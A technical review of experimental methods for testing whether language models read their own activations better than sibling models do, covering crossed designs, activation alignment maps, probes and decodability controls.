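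Writing whole passages this way was harder. An automated judge gave the best pairs of models 60% to 70% of the quality score it gave single models, and other pairs produced nonsense. Among 23 pairs of larger models, success correlated strongly with how often the two models split text into the same tokens (r = 0.898). So part of the agreement at this depth comes from the models' similar vocabularies.

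When Gorbett and Jana repeated the exam with activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network, the score was zero. They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. This seems too strong, because they sent the translated activations straight to the second model's unembedding, skipping its remaining layers. An unembedding is suited to final activations, so even the second model's own mid-layer activations might score badly.

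Murphy and Brostow found agreement in the middle of the network. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They compared these directions across 23 language models from five families using a measure called CKA, which is 0 on average for unrelated arrangements of words and 1 when the arrangements match. Between families, CKA rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 near the end. Comparing the unembeddings alone gave 0.64.

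CKA compares two arrangements without mapping one onto the other, so it can show that they are alike but not that one model can use the other's directions. To test whether it can, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to translate the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. They added each translated direction to the second model's activations and recorded how the scores of about 2,500 other words changed. If the translation worked, adding the translated direction for "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", as the model's own direction for "dog" would.

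Halfway through the network, the effects of directions translated by a rotation had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the effects of the model's own directions. A ridge map, which is more flexible, reached 0.85, so the rotation achieved 92% of the ridge map's correlation. Most of the ridge map's advantage came from stretching some axes more than others. When the word pairs were shuffled before fitting, the correlation was zero or below.

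This is good evidence that separately trained models differ mainly by a rotation, at least in the directions tied to single words. The evidence is weaker for the much else that an activation can hold besides words the model may soon produce. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps to transfer sparse autoencoder weights between models of different sizes, and concluded that small and large models learn very similar spaces.

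Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found much less agreement on fine distinctions. They took 16 models, including some older and smaller ones, and measured how far apart each model placed every pair of sentences in a large sample. They then compared the models' rankings of these distances. The average correlation between two models was about 0.53 over all sentence pairs, but about 0.10 over only the pairs in the closest neighbourhoods.

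Two models might agree that a sentence about bread is far from one about tax, but disagree on which of several bread sentences are most alike. Some of this drop in agreement may be statistical, since neighbouring sentences lie at similar distances and a little noise can reorder them. But the drop also fits the results of *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, where a source's own reader had an advantage mostly on precise facts. Even when two models match well on average, a reader may not recover the particular detail an experimenter asks about.

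### Does the architecture explain the advantage?

Singh and colleagues argue that a model's advantage in explaining itself is "an architectural consequence". They make the argument briefly, in response to Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues among others. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. A model's layers work on activations in that model's own coordinates.
2. Another model has different coordinates, so it needs an extra alignment before it can explain those activations.
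3. This alignment takes data and training and is rarely perfect, so the other model will tend to score lower. (Singh and colleagues leave this step unstated.)
4. The advantage therefore requires no special way of processing one's own states, and it isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

The claim about a model's own coordinates is true by construction, but it applies less neatly to models trained to read activations. Karvonen and colleagues insert activations at layer 1 that may come from the middle layers of the source model. All layers add to the same residual stream, which gives them a common orientation, but middle-layer content doesn't normally occur at layer 1. A model that reads its own activations must still learn to use that content there, although it has a better starting point than a different model would.

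The need for alignment between separately trained models is well supported. The rotation argument explains why it arises, and a fitted projection closed most of Llama-3.1-70B's gap on feature descriptions. How much an imperfect alignment lowers the score has to be measured, but the studies above suggest that the loss is small for broad content and larger for fine detail.

The conclusion follows, but it isn't evidence against introspection, because a model with real self-access would also have coordinates that match its own.

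A sibling that shares the source's coordinates needs no extra alignment, so the argument predicts that the source's own reader will have almost no advantage over it. Li and colleagues found roughly this when Llama-3-8B matched the source's own reader, which supports the argument. But the argument, as stated, can't explain a clear advantage over such a sibling. In the invented experiment, reader A named 70 of its own hidden words and reader B only 45. If the two models have barely diverged, a difference in coordinates is a poor explanation for that gap.

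This wouldn't establish self-access, because the siblings' coordinates might match on average but differ on the content being tested. For example, training A on legal documents may have moved a few directions for legal terms, which would barely change a similarity score computed over general text.

A sibling can also share P's coordinates but lack the weights to use them. Suppose further training teaches P to use the second entry of $(3, 1)$ for the legal sense of a word and to read it with the direction $(0, 1)$. A sibling without that training may have no readout for the second entry, so it would miss the legal sense when given the same activation. Rotating the activation wouldn't help, because the coordinates already match.

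Truong and Phan show that differences between networks can survive alignment. They translated the final layer of one digit-recognising network into another's coordinates and applied it to the second network's activations. From the average scores the translated layer gave each digit, they could tell which of the other networks the layer came from, in all 20 ordered pairs (p = 0.0083). The networks were tiny and had practically no self-knowledge, but each had learned slightly different responses, which no rotation removed.

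Good compatibility doesn't guarantee a high score either, since Bersia and Gaintseva's readers could do worse on the copy they were trained on than siblings' readers did.

Singh and colleagues' argument could be extended to these cases by claiming that weights make better use of the activations they were trained with than other weights do. This is plausible, but it would fit a self-reading advantage of almost any size. To explain a particular advantage, someone has to measure compatibility separately, on the content the readers were asked about, and find a large enough difference. The 5-degree drift in the toy model removed about 3% of the signal, and a loss that small would not ordinarily reduce the number of correct answers from 70 to 45.

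## Choosing readers, sources and siblings

When reader A beats reader B on A's activations, A may have an advantage in reading itself, or it may be better at reading any activation. When A scores higher on its own activations than on B's, A's activations may be easier to read. An experimenter can rule out both better general reading ability and easier activations by having every reader read every source.

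### Reader skill, source difficulty and own-pair excess

Suppose the researcher repeats the hidden-word experiment with two new siblings, A and B, and gets these scores out of 100:

| | Activations from A | Activations from B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 70 | 55 |
| Reader B | 58 | 60 |

We can write the score of reader $r$ on source $s$ as a sum of four parts:

$$S_{rs} = \mu + a_r + b_s + E\,[r = s]$$

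Here $\mu$ is the overall mean when readers read another model, $a_r$ is the reader's skill, and $b_s$ is how easy the source is. The bracket equals 1 when reader and source are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $E$ is the own-pair excess.

Let AB stand for the score of reader A on B's activations. The sum AA + BB contains $2\mu$, both skills, both difficulties and $2E$. The sum AB + BA contains all the same terms except $2E$. Subtracting one from the other therefore gives

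$$E = \frac{AA + BB - AB - BA}{2} = \frac{70 + 60 - 55 - 58}{2} = 8.5$$

This also settles which self-reading advantage to report. If we compare readers, A beats B by 12 points on A's activations and B beats A by 5 on B's, an average of 8.5. If we compare sources, A reads its own activations 15 points better than B's and B reads its own 2 points better than A's, which also averages 8.5.

In Li and colleagues' patching experiment, the own-pair excess is 8.4 points, which supports the view that Llama scored low on itself because its outcomes are hard to predict. For input ablation, the excess is 16.2 points.

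With only two models, $E$ is an average, and we can't tell whether A or B contributes more. With a third model, C, we can. If there were no excess, A's score on itself should equal AB + CA − CB, because the skill of C and the difficulty of B cancel. It should also equal AC + BA − BC, and a least-squares fit averages the two predictions. Whatever A scores above that average is its excess. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, used a design of this kind to test whether models can steer their own activations, and found no own-pair excess.

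The formula assumes that a reader's skill and a source's difficulty add up, which may be wrong. Suppose reader A can name 90% of the recoverable words in either model's activations and reader B can name 60%, while 80 words are recoverable from A's activations and 50 from B's. Reader A then scores 72 on A's activations and 45 on B's, and reader B scores 48 and 30. The formula gives an excess of 4.5 because the better reader is also the easier source, although neither model has any advantage in reading itself. Taking logarithms of the scores first removes the excess. An experimenter should therefore check that an excess remains when the scores are put on a different scale, especially if some are close to zero or 100.

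### The excess still includes compatibility

Removing skill and difficulty doesn't remove compatibility, because compatibility is a property of a pair of models rather than of either one. For example, the toy models P and Q from the previous section have an own-pair excess of (3 + 3 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 3, as large as the whole signal, although neither has any self-access.

We can write this into the equation. Let $c$ be the similarity of the two models' coordinates, where 1 means identical, and let $\gamma$ be the number of points that a rise in similarity from 0 to 1 is worth. Then

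$$E = \gamma(1 - c) + \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is whatever else is special about the own pair. It would include self-access, but also any compatibility that the similarity measure misses. An excess of 8.5 might be all $\sigma$. It might equally be all compatibility, for example if $c$ is 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 85. Two models give us one number for $E$, so they can't tell us how to divide it. To do that, we need siblings that vary in how closely they match the source.

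### What each kind of sibling holds fixed

| Sibling | Shares with the source | Differs in |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Everything | Nothing |
| Same base and data, new fine-tuning seed | Starting coordinates, training data | Order of examples, starting values of any added matrices |
| Same base, different data | Starting coordinates | What each model learned in fine-tuning |
| Adjacent release | Usually the architecture and much of the training | Often several things at once |
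| Same data, new pretraining seed | Architecture, training data | Coordinates throughout |

An exact copy must have an own-pair excess of zero, apart from noise. The activation enters a fresh run, so nothing in the reader could depend on which of two identical files produced it. If an excess appears, the experimenter has made a mistake, such as recording the two sets of activations at different numerical precision. Training two readers from the same weights with different random seeds is also useful, because the difference between their scores shows how much of an apparent advantage could come from luck in training.

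Siblings fine-tuned on different data suit an audit of what a model has learned, but the difference in subject matter can distort the comparison. Suppose A's activations mostly concern legal terms and B's mostly concern cookery. Each reader then gets the subject it handles best when it reads its own activations, which produces an own-pair excess unrelated to whose activations they are. Using the same word list for both sources reduces this problem. Using a sibling fine-tuned on the same data with a new seed reduces it further, because both models were trained on the same subjects.

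A new pretraining seed is useful for the opposite reason, because mismatched coordinates alone should then produce a large excess. If an alignment map removes most of that excess, the mismatch was probably its main cause.

Adjacent releases are convenient because they already exist. Li and colleagues chose readers that differed as little as possible from the source in architecture, size or training. But a new release may be trained on new data and longer documents with different optimizer settings, and the developer may not publish all the changes. If a gap appears, it's hard to say which change caused it.

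Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show how closely an experimenter can match siblings. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, and saved an early and a late checkpoint. They then trained a small adapter on top of each checkpoint to choose for one new character, using the same data, settings and starting values for both adapters. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the later one could accurately state the preferences behind its choices. Even closely matched siblings can therefore differ greatly in how well they report, which is another reason to estimate reader skill instead of assuming it is equal.

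### Plotting score against similarity

With many readers that vary in how similar they are to a source, we can plot each reader's score on that source against its similarity. If compatibility fully explains the scores, the source's own reader should fall on the trend set by the other readers. If something else also helps it, it should score above that trend.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied grammar and word prediction in 21 open models. They compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence, which is a direct measure of its linguistic knowledge, with the model's answers when asked in words. By their definition, a model introspects only to the extent that its answers predict its own probabilities beyond what another model with nearly identical knowledge would predict. They found no evidence of privileged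 access. The study concerns outputs rather than inserted activations, but it shows why the comparison model should be a close one. A comparison with a distant model would count shared knowledge as introspection.

The closest work on activations is an appendix by Li and colleagues, which measured other models' similarity to the source model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. The first was the dot product of the two models' activations on the same text. The second took directions from the source's feature dictionary and correlated each direction's activity in one model with its activity in the other, token by token. By the second measure, Llama-3-8B was 94% similar to the source, the instruction-tuned sibling 89%, Llama-3.1-70B with its pre-trained projection 54%, and Qwen3-8B about 0%. Scores generally rose with similarity, with exceptions such as the 70B model, which described held-out features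 better than its similarity would suggest.

Li and colleagues report no test of whether the source's own reader lies above this trend, but their published values allow a rough one. A straight line through the other four readers predicts a score of 50.0 on full activations for a reader with 100% similarity, and the source's own reader scored 49.7. For activation differences, the line predicts 32.4 and the reader scored 32.0. The LoRA version scored slightly above the line on both, but the closest siblings had full fine-tuning. These results therefore show no clear sign that the source's own reader has an advantage beyond compatibility. The line also predicts that a sibling with 90% similarity would score about 3 points lower on full activations than a reader with 100% similarity, although the slope would differ for another task.

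Four points are too few to settle the matter. Even with more readers, the source's own reader is always at the far right of the plot, so its predicted score is an extrapolation. If scores climb steeply between 94% and 100% similarity, the source's own reader will lie above a straight line even without self-access. To fill this gap, an experimenter might fine-tune the source further, save checkpoints after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and train a reader from each.

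A rotated copy of the source model would score close to 0% on this similarity measure, so Qwen's score of about 0% doesn't mean that Qwen and the source model represent nothing in common. For distant models, similarity measured after fitting an alignment map is more informative, though it is still an average over general text.

The plot and the crossed design work best together, because a reader may score high simply through skill. With several readers and several sources, we can fit

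$$S_{rs} = \mu + a_r + b_s + \gamma\,c_{rs} + \sigma\,[r = s]$$

where $c_{rs}$ is the measured similarity of each pair. A $\sigma$ clearly above zero means that the source's own readers beat what their skill, the difficulty of the sources and a linear effect of similarity would predict. A $\sigma$ near zero is harder to interpret. If A has a mechanism for monitoring its own states, a model 10 training steps away from A probably has nearly the same mechanism, and it may work on A's states too. The benefit would then fade gradually with distance, just as compatibility does, and the fit would assign it to $\gamma$.

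### Equal training for every pair

Most readers need training, so the experimenter must also decide what to train each one on. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the comparison between a model that predicts its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour.

Llama-3-70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a generally more capable model trained on the same data about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, about 17 points less. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, while Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. The own-pair excess, which is the average of the two leads, is 14.8 points. Neither a difference in skill nor one model being harder to predict can account for it. But Binder and colleagues found no such advantage on a test of sycophancy, in which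 the model had to predict whether a user's stated opinion would sway it.

These two models come from different developers, and the comparison includes no sibling of either. It also involved no inserted activations, so mismatched coordinates can't explain the result as simply as they do for activation readers. But as with input ablation, a model can work out its own answer in advance, while an unrelated model that tries this gets a different answer. A sibling that behaves almost identically would get nearly the right answer.

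A more recent experiment found no advantage. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and test its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, but almost always stopped misreading it when the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour.

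One test for privileged access used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both readers and targets. Each model was trained separately on claims about itself and claims about the other, which produced four trained readers. Each training set contained 23,944 examples, and the two readers for a given target had identical data and settings. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per target, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained readers came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the same transcript and question.

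This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who used the same two models and found large advantages when the edit removed a hint. Karvonen and colleagues say they are uncertain why. They suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that a wider range of behaviour requires more training data before any privileged information can help. Another possibility is that the hint task is easier to solve by starting to answer, since its answer is a single letter that the model can probably compute in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that appears somewhere in a long response, at a rate they estimated from many samples, and a model can't easily simulate that before saying yes or no.

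A model that predicts "itself" is a retrained copy, so Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether the retraining mattered. They added a penalty that kept the trained Qwen3-8B close to the original in ordinary conversation. Its behaviour before the follow-up question was almost unchanged, but its predictions didn't improve. For that task at least, drift from the original was probably not the reason the model showed no advantage in predicting itself.

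For activation readers, equal training means training a separate copy of the reader for each cell of the table. The score AB comes from model A after training on B's activations, so two models require four training runs and five models require 25. Every run needs the same texts, the same number of examples and the same stopping rule. Training each reader once, on a mixture with equal amounts from every source, takes fewer runs, but it measures how well a reader handles several sources at once.

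### Equal information for the outsider

Equal training data doesn't guarantee that both readers know the same things when they answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked models to explain their answers and measured how much each explanation helped other models predict what the first model would do. A model's explanations of itself helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those outside models were stronger. But the outside models saw only inputs and outputs, while a model that reasons before answering may draw on its private reasoning. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, so private reasoning can't fully account for it. The comparison didn't include siblings.

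*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports the opposite result. It gave the model and an outsider, Claude Sonnet 4, the same record of the model's past behaviour. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with its actual behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4's had a correlation of 0.28. This shows that most of the useful information was in the record, but Claude Sonnet 4 may just be a better analyst. Without a crossed design, an outsider's greater skill can mask a small own-pair excess.

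In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) also gave a model and an outsider the same record, but they mainly tested whether a model can describe itself well enough for another model to imitate it. They measured the preferences of ten models on 110 either-or questions, asked each model to describe itself, and put the description in another model's prompt. A fidelity score of 1 means that the second model's choices matched the first model's exactly. Unrelated models scored about 0.89 with no description, and on average the descriptions did not raise the score.

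For the matched-information control, the author received its own recorded choices on 90 other questions and wrote a description of itself from them. Another model wrote a description of the author from the same record. If the author knew something about itself beyond the record, its description should have been more useful. Neither description improved fidelity on average, so the control can't show which writer knew more. The second model could follow relevant information, since a list of the author's actual answers raised fidelity to about 0.96. The record was also poor material, because the 90 questions had failed an earlier screening in which their answers changed with the order of the options. The researchers repeated the author-written version with more stable questions and again found no average gain.

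Their results also include a misleading self-advantage. After reading DeepSeek-V3's description of itself, GLM-4.5-Air had a fidelity to DeepSeek-V3 of 0.831, while a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.929, which is 0.098 higher. Most of that gap was there before either model read the description. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.886 without it, and fresh copies of a model typically score about 0.979 against themselves, a gap of about 0.093. The description made both models less like DeepSeek-V3, so the higher score is not good evidence that DeepSeek-V3 understood its own description better. Every self-versus-sibling comparison therefore needs a baseline in which the models don't read the material.

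### Training on the source can create a blind spot

Training a reader on its own source can also make it worse at what the experimenter wants to measure. This happened in Bersia and Gaintseva's secret-word experiment, which used five words. Some fine-tuned copies learned to give clues to their word without saying it, while others learned to refuse any request for it.

A reader for the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time when reading copies that gave clues and had trained only on the secret-word task. Readers trained on copies with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and readers trained on a copy with the same word named it only 35% of the time. With every pair weighted equally, the average own-pair excess (the own-pair mean minus the mean of the other pairs) is −36 points. Counting near misses, such as closely associated words, raised the three figures to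 99%, 86% and 51%. The differences were smaller for copies that refused, but their own readers still had no reliable advantage.

The word was still decodable inside the reader, but when the researchers traced its score through the layers, they found that the reader suppressed it before answering. The cause was the changes that reader training had made to the middle and later layers. A likely reason is that the secret word was present in the activations throughout training. Because it never varied, it didn't help the reader tell examples apart, so the reader may have learned to leave it out of its answers.

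All of these readers came from the same base model and differed mainly in which copy's activations they had trained on. The excess of −36 points is therefore an effect of training exposure, and in another task exposure might just as easily raise the score. An experimenter who trains reader A only on A's activations and reader B only on B's can't separate the effect of exposure from compatibility or self-access. Training a separate reader for every pair makes exposure equal, but if a property never changes in one source, all the readers trained on that source may still be unable to report it. It's safer to ask about properties that vary within each source's training set, and to include a reader that has trained on neither sibling. In this experiment, the reader for the original model would have shown that the secret words were readable and that the fine-tuned readers had lost the ability to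 report them.

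## Matching decodability and reconstruction

The crossed design cancels each source's average difficulty, but only if the effects of reader skill and source difficulty are additive. It also leaves translation losses in the own-pair excess, because a model's own reader works without translation. An experimenter can address both problems before running any reader by checking how much of the answer each source's activations contain and how well translation preserves those activations.

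Decodability matters when one reader reads activations from two sources. If readers A and B receive the same activation from A, they have the same information, so decodability can't explain why one does better. Reconstruction matters whenever a reader receives a translation of another model's activations, because that model's own reader receives the originals.

### How much of the answer a source contains

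A sibling's activation may contain less information about the answer because the sibling computes it somewhere else. Suppose model A has computed the answer "bread" by layer 18, but model B doesn't compute it until layer 24. If the researcher records both at layer 20, every reader, including B itself, will probably do worse on B's activations than on A's.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a system to describe activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on copies fine-tuned to keep a word secret. For six of these words, the system named the word more often from an earlier layer's activations than from layer 24's. It also named secret words far more often at the start of the model's reply than at any other position. A comparison at one fixed layer and position could therefore favour one source by accident.

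Researchers call the classifier that measures decodability a probe. To compare two sources, a researcher can follow these steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompts, with several different prompts for each word, and record the activations.
2. Train one probe on A's activations and another on B's, with the same type of classifier, number of examples and settings.
3. Test each probe on items that it has not seen.
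4. Repeat everything with shuffled labels, to see what score a probe gets when there is nothing to find.

Each source needs its own probe. A probe trained on A's activations would read B's in the wrong coordinates, so its score on B would partly measure how compatible the two coordinate systems are.

What to hold out depends on the property. A probe can't name a word it never saw, so for word identity the researcher should hold out prompts. For a property that many words share, such as being a food, it's better to hold out whole words with all their spellings, so that the probe isn't tested on variants of words it was trained on. In one analysis, *Learning to Read Out* trained probes to predict a word's category from its row in the unembedding matrix. With a random split, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". When variants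 were kept together, median accuracy at the end of training fell from 0.874 to 0.841, and accuracy for one category that had looked decodable stayed at chance throughout.

Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal every problem, so the researchers also ran probes on untrained models. They gave Pythia-6.9B questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" and trained a probe to predict whether the first or second number was correct. The probe scored 86% on the untrained network, where chance was 50%. Random weights still pass on information about the prompt, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has computed the answer.

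A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than its target. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. Most words belong mainly to one category, so the probe may only be recognising the word. Similarly, a probe for "bread" could do well on a short word list by detecting that the word is a food.

Shen and colleagues also warn that a high probe score shows only that information is available, not how much it shapes the activation. They instead predict the whole activation from a list of known features, then drop one feature and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Doing this for both sources would show whether word identity accounts for more of A's activations than of B's, even when ordinary probes score the same. Such a difference could affect a reader, which has to pick out the word from everything else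 in the vector.

### Matching by layer, item or noise

Suppose the probes are right for 85% of A's activations and 72% of B's. The researcher could take B's activations from a later layer, where its probe also reaches 85%. This avoids dropping items or altering activations, but the reader must have trained on both layers. Otherwise, changing the layer replaces a difference in decodability with a difference in format.

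Another option is to keep only the words that both probes identify with similar confidence. Because probe scores are noisy, some words will look matched by luck, so the researcher should choose the words with one pair of probes and check the match with another pair trained on different examples. The words kept may also be unusually easy or common, so the result may not apply to the full list.

The researcher could also add random noise to A's activations until a newly trained probe scores 72%. This keeps all the words, but noise may impair a reader much more or less than it impairs a probe. All three methods can remove a real effect if what makes A's activations clearer is part of what the experiment is meant to detect.

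Matching only the average decodability isn't enough. Suppose the list has 50 legal words and 50 cookery words. Probes recover 45 legal and 30 cookery words from A's activations, and 30 legal and 45 cookery words from B's, so both sources have a decodability of 75%. Reader A can name 90% of the recoverable legal words but only 50% of the recoverable cookery words, and reader B's rates are the reverse. Reader A then scores 55.5 on A's activations (40.5 + 15) and 49.5 on B's (27 + 22.5), while reader B scores 55.5 on B's and 49.5 on A's. The own-pair excess is 6 points, although neither reader treats its own activations differently. Matching word by word, or at least within each subject, would remove this excess.

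### What a probe can find and a reader can't use

Two sources with equal probe scores may not be equally useful to a reader. *Learning to Read Out* shows this with a very simple reader, a model's unembedding matrix (also called its readout).

After 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B ranked "is" above "are" as the next word in "The keys to the cabinet". Replacing the readout with the one from the end of training, while keeping the activation the same, reversed the ranking. The activation evidently contained information that could support the right answer, but the readout at step 1,000 was not using it.

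To choose between the two words, a readout with rows $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ computes

$$m = \langle h,\ w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}} \rangle$$

and prefers "are" if $m$ is positive. A probe isn't limited to this direction, because it learns its own from the labels. Suppose plural subjects give the activation $(1, 2)$ and singular subjects give $(-1, 2)$. A probe that uses the direction $(1, 0)$ separates them perfectly. If the difference between the two readout rows is $(0, 1)$, then $m$ is 2 in both cases, and the readout answers "are" every time.

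Something close to this happened in Pythia-6.9B on simple sentences of the same kind. By step 512, the probe almost always classified the subject correctly as singular or plural. The model's own readout was still at chance, and so was the best readout from the other intermediate checkpoints tested.

The researchers also tested whether the readout's development affects the gap between probe and model by training small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a slower readout, the early gap was larger. It closed by step 1,024 in most runs, but not until step 2,048 in the slowest. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the activations during training, so this experiment doesn't completely isolate the readout, but the swaps do because they leave the activation fixed.

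The gap closed for simple sentences, but other gaps remained at the end of training. On the "which is greater" questions, a probe on the finished Pythia-6.9B scored 100%, while the model ranked the right number higher only 63% of the time. The best alternative readout reached 82%. A probe on the untrained network already scored 86%, so the probe may be computing part of the comparison itself.

Matching probe scores helps rule out missing information, but it doesn't show that a reader can use the information equally well in both sources. If reader A still does better on A's activations, the information there may lie along directions that A's weights already use. Probes trained separately on each source can't detect this representational compatibility.

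Training a reader can close some of this gap. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when answering from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations evidently held clues that the model did not use when answering from the text.

### Translating a sibling's activations

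Translating activations into the reader's coordinates should remove much of the difference in compatibility. The researcher collects pairs of activations on general text unrelated to the experiment and splits them by document into three parts. The researcher fits a rotation or a ridge map on the first part, chooses the penalty on the second, and measures the result on the third. The map must then stay fixed while the readers train and answer.

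Two measures are useful. If $y_i$ is the reader's activation at a token, $\hat y_i$ is the translation of the sibling's activation, and $\bar y$ is the reader's average activation, then explained variance is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y \rVert^2}.$$

It equals 1 for a perfect translation and 0 for a map that always returns the average. Cosine similarity compares the directions of $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ and ignores their lengths, so it is relevant to readers that rescale every activation before using it.

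Cosine similarity can overstate reconstruction quality unless the researcher first subtracts the average activation, because activations from one model often share a large common component. Suppose the average has length 10 and the part that varies between tokens has length 3 and is at right angles to it. A map that always returns the average then has a cosine similarity of $10/\sqrt{109} \approx 0.96$, even though its output contains no information about any particular token and its explained variance is 0.

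High explained variance on general text isn't enough, because the answer may depend on a small part of the activation. The researcher should measure both scores again on the experiment's activations, without refitting the map, and train a new probe on the translated activations. If probe accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, the translation has lost or blurred part of the answer. A rotation won't normally change the accuracy of a newly trained probe, because it moves information but deletes none. The reader's errors on rotated activations show only that some information has moved to directions from which the reader doesn't normally read it.

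A translation can also reduce accuracy. In the readout-swap study, the final readout raised accuracy on Pythia-1B's early activations from 80% to 92.5%. The researchers then rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible across the vocabulary, and accuracy fell to 56.6%. The rotation gave the best average match but evidently disrupted the distinction being tested. Close siblings may need no translation, so an experimenter should also test the readers on their untranslated activations.

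The choice of map matters too. A ridge map fitted on only a hundred hidden-word activations can easily memorise where each one should go, and then the map, rather than the reader, will have learned the task. The same problem arises when a flexible adapter is trained together with the reader on question-and-answer pairs, as in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. A good score then shows what the adapter and reader can do together, but not how much the reader could use from a plain translation.

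Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trainable layer. Truong and Phan suggest, but did not test, that this layer could absorb exactly the differences between networks that a researcher wants to find. A simple check is to refit the map with the pairs shuffled. If readers still do well with its output, the score doesn't come from a match between the two models.

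Fitting the map on text that resembles the test prompts is a milder version of the same mistake. If every test prompt begins "Tell me about" and the map was fitted on thousands of such prompts, it may translate their activations well and most others badly. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence of how compatible the models are in general. Fitting the map on unrelated text avoids this, but the map may do worse on the test prompts than on the text used to evaluate it, which is another reason to report explained variance on both.

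### Giving a model's own activations an equal loss

Suppose the translation from A to B explains 81% of the variance. Reader B then gets an imperfect copy of A's activations while reader A gets the originals, so reader A might do better only because of the missing 19%. To make the comparison fair, each reader's own model's activations should be degraded by a similar amount before the reader gets them.

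One way is to make a round trip, translating A's activations into B's coordinates and back with a second map. This should remove anything that B's coordinates can't represent, so reader A loses roughly the kind of content that reader B never received.

Whether the round trip works depends on the map. Rotations leave the original activation unchanged, because the best rotation from B to A is the exact inverse of the best rotation from A to B.

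With least-squares maps, the round trip has some error, but usually less than the one-way translation. Suppose we compare a single direction in each model, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The best prediction of B's value $y$ from A's value $x$ is $0.9x$, so reader B's input leaves 19% of the variance unexplained. Translating back multiplies by 0.9 again, so reader A receives $0.81x$. The error is $0.19x$, and its variance is $0.19^2$, or 3.6% of the original. If every direction shrank equally, the shrinkage would not affect a reader that rescales its input.

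The alternative is to add noise that resembles the translation error. The researcher translates B's activations into A's coordinates on held-out text and records the error for each token, then adds one of these errors, chosen at random, to each of A's activations in the experiment. The added noise matches the translation error in overall size and is also larger in the directions where translation is worse. Ordinary random noise would spread evenly over all directions, including many that the reader may ignore.

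| Treatment of own activations | What it preserves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original activation | Own reader has an unfair advantage |
| Round trip by rotation | The original activation | Looks like a control but changes nothing |
| Round trip by least squares or ridge | The link between each item and the content it loses | Usually loses less than a one-way translation |
| Noise from translation errors | The typical size and direction of the errors | Breaks the link between errors and items |

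The broken link matters if translation always loses the same information. For example, if B has no separate direction for the legal sense of "consideration", translating from A to B would blur that word every time, while random noise would blur it only occasionally. Using both methods is safer than using one alone. Each reader should also be trained on activations treated the same way as its test items, since otherwise the noise may be unfamiliar to the reader as well as damaging.

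### How Truong and Phan audited an alignment

Even with a suitable map, mistakes in the code or gaps in the data can produce a false difference between models. Truong and Phan checked for several such mistakes when they translated the final layer of one digit-recognising network, the donor, into the coordinates of another, the recipient.

The final layer multiplies an activation by a matrix $W_B$ and adds a constant $b_B$. With $Q$ as the fitted rotation, and $\mu_B$ and $\mu_A$ as the average activations of donor and recipient, the translated layer is

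$$\tilde W = W_B Q, \qquad \tilde b = b_B + W_B\,\mu_B - \tilde W \mu_A.$$

They first checked that the translation was exact for the donor. Moving the donor's own activations into the new coordinates and applying the translated layer should give the same output as before, and it did, with a relative error of about $10^{-15}$, which is only rounding. This check catches mistakes such as a transposed matrix or a forgotten average, but it doesn't show that the two networks match, because any rotation would pass it, even a random one. On held-out images, the error between networks was 12% to 19%, depending on the pair.

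Next, they tested whether the error came from directions the data had left undetermined. Each activation had 512 numbers, but in the three networks they examined, the activations occupied only 45 to 50 directions, so the fit did not determine how to rotate the other 460 or so. They kept the rotation fixed where the data determined it and repeatedly chose the rest at random. The outputs barely changed, so the undetermined directions were not the cause of the error. Fitting the rotation on new samples of images also made almost no difference.

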